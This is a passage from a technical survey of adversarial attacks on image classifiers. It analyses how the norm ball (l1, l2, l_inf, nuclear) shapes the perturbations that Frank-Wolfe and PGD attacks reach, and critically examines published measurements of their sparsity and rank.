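The same experiments bear on how the distortion set affects training. To first order, training on equal parts of clean and attacked images adds a penalty of $\tfrac{r}{2}\|G\|_*$ to the loss. Attacks in an $\ell_\infty$ ball therefore penalise the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, $\ell_2$ attacks penalise its $\ell_2$ norm and, by the same algebra, nuclear-norm attacks penalise its spectral norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were surprised that the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties gave almost identical results after they matched the radii. The two gradient norms were nearly proportional across their networks. They did not test spectral penalties, and the proportionality they observed does not determine the gradient's singular values.

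The curvature of the loss determines how small the radius must be. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance, the linear prediction is wrong by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. Chen and colleagues assume such a bound, though they grant that deep networks in general do not satisfy it. In the four-pixel example under an $\ell_1$ limit, the best pixel beats the runner-up by $8r - 6r = 2r$. Each prediction may be off by $\tfrac{L}{2}r^2$, so the choice of pixel is certain to be right only if $r$ is below $2/L$. An $\ell_\infty$ step of radius $r$ has Euclidean length $r\sqrt{n}$, so its possible error is $n$ times that of the one-pixel step. At larger radii, the gradient at the original image may no longer point to the best perturbation, so attackers recompute it as they go.

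## Theory: which solutions iterative attacks reach

The distortion set restricts where an attack can stop, even when the gradient changes from step to step, because any solution has to fit the gradient there.

### The exposed-face condition

Let $B$ be the ball of allowed perturbations of radius $r$, and suppose that the loss has a local maximum over $B$ at $\delta^{\star}$. Write $G^{\star}$ for the gradient there, and take any other point $v$ of $B$. Since $B$ is convex, the attacker can move a short way from $\delta^{\star}$ towards $v$ without leaving it. The loss initially changes at the rate $\langle G^{\star}, v-\delta^{\star}\rangle$ along this path. A positive rate would contradict the local maximum, so

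$$\langle G^{\star}, v\rangle \ \le\ \langle G^{\star}, \delta^{\star}\rangle \quad \text{for every } v \in B, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \langle G^{\star}, \delta^{\star}\rangle = r\,\|G^{\star}\|_* .$$

The solution $\delta^{\star}$ is therefore a point that the linear oracle could return when given the gradient $G^{\star}$ there. The points of a convex set that optimize a given linear objective form an exposed face, so $\delta^{\star}$ lies in the face exposed by $G^{\star}$.

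Fan, Jeong and colleagues (2019) call this relation alignment in *Polar Alignment and Atomic Decomposition*. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for optimality when minimising a convex function over such a set. An attacker who raises a deep network's loss is minimising the negative loss, which is generally not convex, so alignment is still necessary but no longer guarantees optimality. When $G^{\star}$ is zero, every point of the ball satisfies the condition, because all points are equally good to first order.

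For each norm, the condition holds when the inequalities behind the one-step formulas become equalities. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, this requires every changed pixel to have the largest gradient magnitude and to move in the direction of its gradient. Applying the same argument to singular values gives the condition for the nuclear norm, and Fan and colleagues also derive the condition for the group norm.

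| Norm | Perturbation at a solution with non-zero gradient | What the condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | every pixel with non-zero gradient is at the limit | pixels with zero gradient |
| $\ell_2$ | parallel to the gradient, with length $r$ | nothing |
| $\ell_1$ | changes only pixels tied for the largest gradient magnitude | division of the budget among them |
| Nuclear | uses only singular directions tied for the largest singular value | division of the budget among them |
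| Spectral | every singular direction with non-zero singular value is at the limit | directions in which the gradient is zero |
| Groups, $\ell_2$ inside | changes only blocks tied for the longest gradient, each parallel to its gradient | division of the budget among them |

The sparsity of an $\ell_1$ solution and the rank of a nuclear-norm solution thus depend on the number of ties. Exact ties are unlikely at the original image but common at a solution, because the attack can create them.

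The table omits the box constraint. The intersection of the ball and the box is also convex, so the general condition still holds, but a pixel that has reached black or white can have a larger gradient than the pixels that can still change.

### A loss on two pixels

Suppose that changing two pixels by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss by

$$3a + 2b + 4ab .$$

The last term makes the changes reinforce each other when they have the same sign. The partial derivatives are $3+4b$ and $2+4a$, so the gradient at the original image is $(3, 2)$, and the best single step in the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 is $(1, 0)$. After this step the gradient is $(3, 6)$. The derivative for the second pixel is now twice that for the first, so the condition fails.

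The maximum lies on the edge where $a+b=1$. There the rise equals $2 + 5a - 4a^2$, which is largest at $a = 0.625$. At the solution $(0.625, 0.375)$, both partial derivatives are 4.5, so the pixels are tied, as the condition requires. This solution raises the loss by 3.56, compared with 3 for the single step, and changes two pixels instead of one. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, the single step and the maximum are both $(1, 1)$.

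The rows of the next table differ in distortion set, radius, starting point and stopping time. Unless otherwise noted, the attack starts at the original image, has radius 1 and runs until it converges.

| Setting | Final perturbation |
|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ ball | $(0.625,\ 0.375)$ |
| $\ell_2$ ball | $(0.75,\ 0.66)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| $\ell_1$ ball, radius 0.2 | $(0.2,\ 0)$ |
| $\ell_1$ ball, stopped after one full Frank-Wolfe step | $(1,\ 0)$ |
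| $\ell_1$ ball, stopped after one PGD step of size 0.1 | $(0.3,\ 0.2)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball, started at $(-0.9,\ -0.9)$ | $(-1,\ -1)$ |

The radius matters because curvature has more effect over longer distances. Up to an $\ell_1$ radius of $r = 0.25$, the solution changes only the first pixel. Beyond that, the first pixel's share of the budget is $(1+4r)/(8r)$, which falls towards one half as $r$ grows. The curvature bound from the one-step theory gives the same threshold. The gradient changes by at most $L=4$ per unit of distance, so the first pixel is guaranteed to stay ahead while its lead of $r$ exceeds the combined error of $4r^2$, which holds for $r < 0.25$.

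Curvature can also keep a perturbation concentrated. If the last term were $-4ab$, the $\ell_1$ maximum would stay at $(1, 0)$. Along the edge between two single-pixel perturbations, the original loss curves downward and peaks in the middle, but the altered loss curves upward, so it is largest at an end. The ends are extreme points of the ball, meaning points that are not mixtures of other points in it. The extreme points of the $\ell_1$ ball change one pixel, and those of the nuclear ball have rank one. The shape of the set determines its extreme points, but whether the attack ends at one of them depends on the curvature of the model's loss.

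The last row of the table shows an inferior local maximum. At $(-1, -1)$ the gradient is $(-1, -2)$, so both pixels are at the limit in the direction of their gradient and the condition holds, although the loss is 1 lower than at the original image. A PGD attack with very small steps ends there from about 7 per cent of uniformly random starting points in the square. The $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 contains no second local maximum of this loss, so an attack in that ball converges to the same result from any start. Attackers guard against bad starts by running an attack from several starting points. Liang and colleagues note that the methods in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, run five times by default.

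### Frank-Wolfe iterates are mixtures

The Frank-Wolfe method has a structure of its own, which holds before it converges and for any loss. Each step replaces the current perturbation with a weighted average of itself and the oracle's latest answer. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, write out the result of $k$ such steps from a zero perturbation:

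$$\delta_k = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \alpha_l\, s_l , \qquad \alpha_l = \gamma_l \prod_{i=l+1}^{k-1} (1-\gamma_i) .$$

Here $s_l$ is the oracle's output at step $l$ and $\gamma_l$ is the step size. With an $\ell_1$ limit, each output changes one pixel value, so after $k$ steps at most $k$ values differ from the original. With a group-norm limit, at most $k$ blocks change. With a nuclear-norm limit, each output has rank one, so the perturbation has rank at most $k$. After 20 steps, the perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour channel has rank at most 20, whatever the model. From 224 steps onward, the bound no longer restricts the perturbation, because a matrix of that size cannot have rank above 224.

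This guarantee depends on the starting point. If the attacker starts at a random point in the ball, that point stays in the mixture with weight $\prod_i (1-\gamma_i)$, and it usually has full rank and changes every pixel. A first step of full length, $\gamma_0 = 1$, removes that point from the mixture.

Early oracle answers also stay in the iterate. With the common step size $\gamma_t = 2/(t+2)$, the first one still has a weight of 1/210 after 20 steps, even if it was poor. Fan and colleagues point out that the method can therefore collect components unrelated to the face that contains the solution. They tested this on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. After ten iterations, ordinary Frank-Wolfe gave solutions of estimated rank 6, while a variant that took its singular directions from the final gradient reached the same residuals with rank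 1. The problem was convex and did not involve images, but it shows that the iterations can add patterns the solution does not need. Some variants correct for this. Away-step Frank-Wolfe, for instance, can reduce the weight of earlier answers that turned out badly.

In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the oracle's answers are patterns of signs that change every pixel, so mixing them produces no sparsity. It produces intermediate values instead. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign receives the full weighted total, while one whose gradient flips receives a partly cancelled one. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure this with the ratio of the perturbation's Euclidean length to the largest length possible in the ball:

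$$\frac{\|\delta_k\|_2}{r\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{1 - 2\sum_{l<j} \alpha_l \alpha_j (1-\cos\beta_{lj})} ,$$

where the weights sum to one and $\beta_{lj}$ is the angle between the sign patterns at steps $l$ and $j$. If a quarter of the signs flip between two steps with weights 1/3 and 2/3, the ratio is 0.88. By the exposed-face condition, a converged solution has a ratio of 1 unless some gradient entries are zero. A ratio well below 1 therefore suggests that the attack has stopped early or has reached a region where much of the gradient has vanished.

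Early stopping can also keep a perturbation small in the norm that constrains it. After $k$ steps of constant size $\gamma$ from zero, the perturbation's norm is at most a fraction $1-(1-\gamma)^k$ of the radius, which is 41 per cent for five steps of size 0.1. This can explain why the $\ell_\infty$ attacks of Chen and colleagues on ImageNet, which succeeded after about five steps on average, used less than half the permitted radius.

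### How projection arrives at a solution

PGD can stop at exactly the same points as Frank-Wolfe. A gradient step followed by projection leaves a perturbation unchanged only if no other point of the ball lies further along the gradient, which is again the exposed-face condition. The two methods can still reach different points in this shared set, and their intermediate perturbations differ.

The result of PGD depends largely on the step size. In the two-pixel example, a first step of size $\gamma$ leads to $(3\gamma, 2\gamma)$ before projection. If $\gamma$ is at most 0.2, this point lies inside the $\ell_1$ ball, so projection does nothing. The perturbation is then a multiple of the gradient, and the shape of the set has not yet affected it. For $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 1, projection returns a point on the edge with both pixels changed, such as $(0.75, 0.25)$ for $\gamma = 0.5$. For $\gamma$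 of 1 or more, it returns $(1, 0)$, the oracle's answer.

Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, proves that for any compact convex set, projecting a sufficiently long multiple of the gradient gives an answer arbitrarily close to the oracle's. If the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, as the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls do, some finite length gives an exact answer.

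The nuclear ball behaves like the $\ell_1$ ball if the gradient has a single largest singular value. Projection subtracts a common amount from the singular values and sets any that would become negative to zero. For the gradient with singular values 10 and 5 from the one-step theory, a step of size 0.1 leads to singular values 1 and 0.5. Projection onto the ball of radius 1 reduces these to 0.75 and 0.25, so the perturbation has rank two. A step of size 0.2 or more would have given rank one. (The formula that Fan and colleagues print for this projection caps each singular value at 1. That projects onto the spectral ball and would leave the pair 1 and 0.5 outside the nuclear one.)

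Attackers cannot get sparse perturbations simply by taking long steps. Chen and colleagues observe that plain PGD needs a large step size to make any progress, since gradients near a correctly classified image are small. But large steps soon take the iterate out of the distortion set, and projection then keeps returning it to nearly the same point. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports attacks on the convolutional network ResNet-56 in small $\ell_1$ balls around CIFAR-10 images. PGD changed almost every pixel value, while Frank-Wolfe changed one to three on average, possibly because PGD's steps were short.

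The box constraint can also make PGD project to the wrong point. Many implementations project onto the norm ball and the pixel box one after the other. Liang and colleagues prove that this gives the exact projection for $\ell_\infty$ but not in general for $\ell_2$, where the result satisfies both constraints but may not be the nearest point that does. They also cite work that found that projecting in sequence harms $\ell_1$ attacks.

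### What each step costs

The full singular value decomposition in a nuclear projection takes on the order of $mn\min(m,n)$ operations for an $m$-by-$n$ matrix. Combettes and Pokutta give the cost of approximating the leading singular pair with the Lanczos algorithm as

$$O\!\left(\nu\,\ln(m+n)\,\sqrt{\sigma_1/\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the number of non-zero entries, $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in it. An image gradient usually has few zeros, so $\nu$ is close to $mn$. The comparison is then between $\min(m,n)$ and $\ln(m+n)\sqrt{\sigma_1/\epsilon}$. With a permitted error of 1 per cent, these are 224 and about 61 for a 224-by-224 channel, but 32 and about 42 for a CIFAR-10 channel. The formulas omit constant factors, so the figures are only rough, but they suggest that the oracle's advantage is modest on small images. In the timings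 of Combettes and Pokutta the advantage grew with the size of the matrix.

Projection can never take fundamentally less computation than an approximate oracle, because Woodstock's construction turns one projection into an approximate oracle's output with a single extra multiplication. It is not known whether any compact convex set has a projection that takes less computation than its exact oracle. Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts say that the number of these passes largely determines how much computation adversarial training with PGD takes, so a faster oracle saves little unless the method also needs few steps.

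### What convergence guarantees

The Frank-Wolfe gap measures how far a perturbation is from satisfying the exposed-face condition:

$$g(\delta) = \max_{v \in B} \langle G, v - \delta\rangle = r\,\|G\|_* - \langle G, \delta\rangle ,$$

where $G$ is the gradient at $x+\delta$. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the condition holds. At $(1, 0)$ in the $\ell_1$ example it is $6 - 3 = 3$.

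Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps even when the objective is not convex. Chen and colleagues extended the result to attacks with momentum, which give the oracle a running average of gradients instead of the latest one. With a suitable constant step size, their bound is

$$\min_{1 \le k \le T} g(\delta_k) \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_\beta\, L D^2 h_0}{T}} , \qquad C_\beta = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} .$$

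Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, $D$ is the Euclidean diameter of the set, $h_0$ is the difference between the best achievable loss and the starting loss, and $\beta$ is the share of the old average kept at each step. Without momentum, $C_\beta$ is 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), an introduction to the method, states that this rate is optimal.

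The guarantee covers only the best of the $T$ iterates, which need not be the last, and it assumes a smoothness that deep networks generally lack. It also does not ensure that the loss reached is high. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) describes the gap as a local property that is generally unrelated to the distance from the global optimum. In the two-pixel example, the gap is zero both at $(1, 1)$, where the loss has risen by 9, and at $(-1, -1)$, where it has fallen by 1.

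Nor does a small gap guarantee a sparse perturbation. For the $\ell_1$ ball we can rewrite the gap as

$$g(\delta) = \sum_i |\delta_i|\,\big(\|G\|_\infty - \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,G_i\big) + \big(r - \|\delta\|_1\big)\,\|G\|_\infty .$$

The first part of the gap is the budget used on inferior pixels, weighted by how inferior they are, and the second is the unused budget. Many tiny changes to inferior pixels may add almost nothing to the gap, so an attack can be close to a sparse solution by this measure while still changing most of the image.

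Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used the gap to monitor $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by final gap and found that, as the gap decreased, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly. They also tracked attacks on 20 individual images. The gap fell steadily towards zero in every case, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. The gap therefore indicates how close an attack is to converging, which the loss alone does not. The spread in losses is not evidence of bad local maxima, because each loss curve came from a different image.

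Many attacks stop before they reach their best result. Liang and colleagues ran two AutoAttack methods far beyond their default iteration limit on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The iteration that gave the best result varied from image to image and mostly came after the default limit. Even the extended limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations were sometimes too short. A pattern in the output of a standard attack may therefore reflect the steps the attack took as much as the solution it was approaching.

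### When the radius is larger than necessary

If many perturbations are equally good, running more iterations does not determine which pattern an attack produces. Liang and colleagues explain this with a simple loss that is 1 if the classifier makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. Once the ball extends past the decision boundary, every point of the ball on the far side maximizes this loss. Some of these points may change a few pixels a lot, while others change many pixels a little.

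Suppose that the prediction in the two-pixel example changes once the loss has risen by 2. Every point on the $\ell_1$ edge from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ then succeeds, as do many points inside the ball. The gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero throughout the interior of this successful region, so every point there satisfies the exposed-face condition, and the condition imposes no structure on the perturbation. Similarly, when an attack stops at its first success or uses a loss capped just past the boundary, the successful perturbation it returns depends on the starting point, the solver and the step size. A loss that keeps rising past the boundary breaks most of these ties and would select $(0.625, 0.375)$ here, but this choice depends on the loss function as well as the distortion set.

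In practice, the allowed radius is often larger than an attack needs. Liang and colleagues estimated the size of the $\ell_1$ perturbation needed for each of the 88 CIFAR-10 images. The median was 7.3 with their own solver, while the customary budget is 12. They also cite Mądry and colleagues' observation that gradient attacks find distinct near-best solutions scattered through the ball. Shirian and colleagues' results fit this account too, since capping $\ell_1$ attacks produced flatter perturbations that succeeded at about the same $\ell_1$ norm.

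The min-radius form removes the excess. In the example, the smallest $\ell_1$ perturbation that raises the loss by 2 is about $(0.44, 0.19)$, with norm 0.62, and no other perturbation of that size succeeds. The single-pixel alternative would need a change of 0.67. The exposed-face condition also applies here, but with the gradient of the margin, which is the amount by which the best wrong class outscores the true one. If this gradient is not zero at the smallest successful perturbation, the perturbation must lie in the face that the gradient exposes. Otherwise, a slightly smaller perturbation would also cross the boundary.

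A face can still contain more than one solution. If the prediction changed as soon as $a + b$ reached 0.6, then $(0.6, 0)$, $(0, 0.6)$ and every mixture of the two would be smallest in the $\ell_1$ norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, pixels that do not affect the margin can change by any amount up to the radius without making the perturbation larger. Liang and colleagues point out that all such solutions have the same radius, so an exact solver would give the same robustness for the image whichever one it found. Actual solvers are only approximate, so part of the difference between two solvers' perturbations can still come from a difference in size. On the same 88 images, FAB, the min-radius attack in AutoAttack, gave a median $\ell_1$ radius of 10.5 instead of 7.3.

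## Measurements of how perturbations differ between sets

The theory predicts how a perturbation should look once an attack has converged. But attacks often stop before they converge, and when the radius is large, many perturbations are equally optimal. Several groups have therefore measured the perturbations that attacks actually return.

### Density across pixels

To measure how evenly an attack spreads its changes over an image, Liang and colleagues used the ratio

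$$\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2} .$$

The ratio is 1 if a single value changes and $\sqrt{n}$ if all $n$ values change by the same amount. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the maximum is 388. In the first four-pixel example, perturbation $a$ has a ratio of 1.4, while $b$ and $c$ reach the maximum of 2. Scaling a perturbation does not change the ratio.

They computed the ratio for 500 images from ImageNet-100. In the max-loss form, they tested every combination of three distortion sets (the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls), two losses (cross-entropy and margin) and two solvers. The solvers were APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size, and PWCF, their own adaptation of a general-purpose optimiser. The network had no adversarial training, and every attack on it succeeded, so the comparison included no failed attacks. In the min-radius form, they compared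 FAB with PWCF for the same three norms.

With the solver and loss held fixed, perturbations became denser from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$. Changing the loss also shifted the ratios, more for PWCF than for APGD. The solver mainly affected the spread, with PWCF's ratios varying more from image to image than APGD's or FAB's. Liang and colleagues present these results as histograms without averages, so the effects can only be ranked roughly. The set had the most consistent effect, shifting the ratios in the same direction for every solver and loss.

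Part of the loss's effect probably comes from the caps that Liang and colleagues put on it in PWCF. They capped the margin at 0.01, just past the decision boundary, and cross-entropy at about 4.6, which an attack reaches only when the true class's probability falls to 1 in 100. An attack on the capped cross-entropy therefore usually has to go further past the boundary, and it may stop in a different part of the region of successful perturbations. In the min-radius form, the wide spread more likely comes from ties at the same radius and imperfect solutions, because excess radius can't explain it.

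Duhme and colleagues examined the norms between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, raising $p$ in steps of 0.05. They attacked nine networks, five convolutional and four transformers, on four image datasets. For each network, dataset and norm they chose the radius at which accuracy fell to a third of its value on clean images. One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is a rescaled version of the same ratio:

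$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1} .$$

The sparsity measure runs from 0 for perfectly even changes to 1 for a single changed value. Smoothness was measured in three ways: how much a perturbation changes under blurring, how much it changes when a filter removes its high frequencies, and how well neighbouring pixels predict each value. The best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations lay at $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on the network and the dataset.

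This compromise partly reflects how they scaled the measures. In their summary curves each measure runs from 0 to 1, so a measure that barely varies with $p$ counts as much as one that varies a lot. They also used a version of APGD at $p=1$ but a Frank-Wolfe method for every larger $p$, including $p=1.01$ as a stand-in for $\ell_1$.

A trained classifier can detect differences that a single measure misses. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) tested whether a classifier could distinguish CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made under an $\ell_2$ limit from those made under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. It was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for FGSM, depending on the attacked network. For DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest linearised decision boundary, it was right only 60 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering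 adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained networks to identify both the attack algorithm and its parameters. They reached 85 per cent accuracy with a fingerprint based on JPEG compression, so the algorithm and its settings also leave traces in the image.

### Corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball

The exposed-face condition implies that a converged $\ell_\infty$ attack ends at a vertex of the ball unless some gradient entries are zero. Moon, An and Song (2019) checked this in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* by running PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255. They plotted the distribution of the noise and concluded that the solutions lay mostly on vertices. They found similar results on ImageNet.

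They give no percentage, and the distribution shows only how many individual values reach the limit. A perturbation is at a vertex only if all its values reach the limit, and a CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 values. The solver may also bias values toward the extremes. In their attack experiments, PGD moved each value by 2/255 per step, so a value whose gradient kept its sign could cross from one limit to the other in eight steps.

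Moon and colleagues also tested whether an attacker loses anything by considering only vertices. They wrote a search that changes every value by the full positive or negative amount, then flips groups of values to raise the loss, using the network's outputs but no gradients. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded on 48.0 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for 20 steps of PGD. In this setting, the vertices therefore contain adversarial examples for about as many images as PGD can successfully attack by searching the whole ball.

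On ImageNet the search did worse than PGD, especially at small radii. At a radius of 0.01, it succeeded on 81.3 per cent of images, compared with 99.5 per cent for PGD. The search had at most 10,000 queries per image and started from coarse blocks of pixels, so the gap does not show that the vertices lack good solutions.

### Sparse perturbations in small $\ell_1$ balls

Korotkova and Katrutsa compared PGD with several Frank-Wolfe variants in December 2025. They attacked a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and both ResNet-56 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Their tables cover $\ell_1$ balls, with FGSM in an $\ell_\infty$ ball as a reference, and include results for ResNet-56 after ten steps at the largest radius, 64/255. ResNet-56's accuracy without an attack was 94.37 per cent.

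| Attack | Accuracy after attack (%) | Average number of values changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19 | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08 | 2.78 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.13 | 2.01 |
| Away-step Frank-Wolfe | 92.10 | 2.79 |

Ten Frank-Wolfe steps could have changed ten values, so the oracle must have selected the same few repeatedly. On the logistic regression, whose loss is closer to linear, three steps changed 1.01 values on average.

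These attacks did little damage because the budget was tiny. An $\ell_1$ radius of 64/255 allows a total change of 0.25 over the whole image, about 1/48 of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12. FGSM at the same nominal radius cut accuracy to 20.9 per cent, but an $\ell_\infty$ radius of that size lets every value in the image change by 0.25, so the total change can reach 771. The comparison therefore does not support Korotkova and Katrutsa's remark that other norms generally give more effective attacks.

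The dense PGD perturbations are also poor examples of $\ell_1$ solutions. A single Frank-Wolfe step, which changes one value, lowered accuracy to 92.88 per cent, well below the accuracy after ten PGD steps, so PGD had evidently not come close to the best perturbation in the ball.

The more advanced variants did not improve on plain Frank-Wolfe. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that the variants' perturbations were too sparse to be effective, but the measurements provide little support for this explanation. After ten steps, the momentum version changed fewer values than the plain one, but the accuracy differed by only 0.05 percentage points, or five images in 10,000. After five steps, it again changed fewer values (1.71 against 2.37) and was slightly more effective. The away-step version changed about as many values as the plain one.

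The transformer results probably contain a copying error. The row for ten steps of plain Frank-Wolfe has the same four accuracies and 2.78 changed values as the ResNet-56 row, and only the running time differs. Every other $\ell_1$ attack in the table left the transformer's accuracy within 0.07 points of its original 97.28 per cent. Without the doubtful row, these results don't show that plain Frank-Wolfe did better than the alternatives on the transformer.

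### Singular values of ordinary attacks

Perturbations can also be concentrated in part of the singular value spectrum without a nuclear-norm limit. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) compared the singular values of images before and after ordinary PGD attacks, using 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks mainly changed one portion of the spectrum, and the researchers concluded that the perturbations were approximately low-rank. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar analysis of convolutional networks and a transformer, with 1,000 images per setting. It used PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation. About 70 per cent of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80 per cent on CUB-200,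 a collection of bird photographs.

However, a change in an image's singular values is a poor guide to the rank of the perturbation. Take the image and perturbation

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbed image has the same singular values as the original, 0.6 and 0.2, but the perturbation has full rank, with two equal singular values of 0.4. Adding 0.1 to all four pixels is a rank-one perturbation, but it changes both singular values of the image.

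The same problem arises with small perturbations. If the image's singular values are distinct and non-zero, the $i$-th one changes to first order by $u_i^{\top} \delta\, v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the image's singular vectors. A 224-by-224 channel has 224 of these first-order changes, while the perturbation has 50,176 components in the basis defined by the singular vectors. The other components can give the perturbation any rank without affecting the first-order changes.

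Savostianova and colleagues also measured the nuclear norm of the perturbations and found that it was larger on ordinarily trained networks than on adversarially trained ones. If the attacks had the same $\ell_2$ length in both cases, a smaller nuclear norm means that the perturbation was concentrated in fewer singular directions, just as a smaller $\ell_1$ norm would mean that it was concentrated in fewer pixels. Training would then have changed this concentration while the distortion set stayed the same. This does not establish that either group of perturbations was close to low rank. Elsewhere they explain the advantage of their own low-rank attack by noting that ordinary PGD spreads its nuclear norm over many singular directions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that PGD's perturbations are approximately low-rank.

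Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They kept only the top 20 per cent of the singular values in perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 images. The median $\ell_2$ norm was 2.27 for the original attacks and 2.44 for the reconstructed ones. Truncation alone would reduce the norm, since the squared $\ell_2$ norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so they probably enlarged the truncated perturbations until these fooled the network again.

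On that reading, the two medians give a rough estimate of the concentration. Near a flat decision boundary, the smallest successful perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. If truncation keeps a share $e$ of its squared length, the truncated version must be $1/\sqrt{e}$ times as long as the original to reach the boundary. The medians differ by a factor of 1.075, so $e$ is about 0.87. In a large square matrix of independent random noise, the top fifth of the singular values holds about 54 per cent of the squared length, so the truncated version would have to be 37 per cent longer than the original. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations therefore seem much more concentrated than noise. But a fifth of the singular values of a 224-by-224 channel is about 45 patterns, so the truncated perturbations are low rank only in a loose sense.

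### Two meanings of "low-rank"

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. It uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix with one row for each class, where row $i$ is the gradient of the score $f^i$. Let $k$ be the strongest wrong class, and linearise the scores around the image. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that makes the scores of $k$ and the true class $y$ equal is

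$$\delta^{\star} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad w = \nabla f^k(x) - \nabla f^y(x), \qquad m = f^y(x) - f^k(x).$$

Since $w$ is the difference of two rows of the Jacobian, $\delta^{\star}$ lies in the subspace that the rows span. With $C$ classes, this subspace has dimension at most $C$, which is usually far less than the number of pixel values.

The calculation is correct, but it limits the dimension of a subspace of images and not the rank of the perturbation as a matrix. The gradient from the one-step theory,

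$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

shows the difference. All its multiples lie on one line, a subspace of dimension one, yet every non-zero multiple has rank two, the highest possible. In the other direction, the four perturbations that each change a single pixel all have rank one, but together they span the whole space. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the bound of 1,000 would say nothing about matrix rank even if the two quantities were the same, because a 224-by-224 channel can't have a rank above 224.

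Liu and colleagues extend the argument to iterative attacks by observing that every gradient is a combination of Jacobian rows. This is true at each step, but the Jacobian changes as the image moves, unless the attack stays within a region where the network is linear. In the two-pixel example, one step changed the gradient of the loss from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 6)$, and these two directions span the whole plane. After $T$ steps, the perturbation may combine directions from $T$ different row spaces, which together can have up to $TC$ dimensions.

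Standard $\ell_\infty$ PGD can also leave the row space in one step, because it replaces the gradient with its signs. The sign matrix of $G$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and is not a multiple of $G$. Clamping pixels to the valid range can have the same effect.

Liu and colleagues suggest saving memory during adversarial training by storing each perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. This requires the perturbations to have low matrix rank, which their proof does not establish, so the case for it depends on measurements like the truncation experiment.

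### Changing the objective or the set

Experiments with universal perturbations separate the effect of the objective from that of the set. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, constructed such patterns by disturbing a hidden layer of the network as much as possible. If $J_j$ is the Jacobian of that layer at image $x_j$, they solve

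$$\max_{v} \ \sum_j \|J_j v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = 1 .$$

The solution is called a $(p,q)$-singular vector. The distortion set depends on $p$, while $q$ determines how the objective measures the disturbance in the hidden layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians into one matrix $J$ and repeat the update

$$v \ \leftarrow\ \psi_{p'}\big(J^{\top} \psi_q(Jv)\big), \qquad \psi_r(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,|z|^{r-1}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1{p'} = 1,$$

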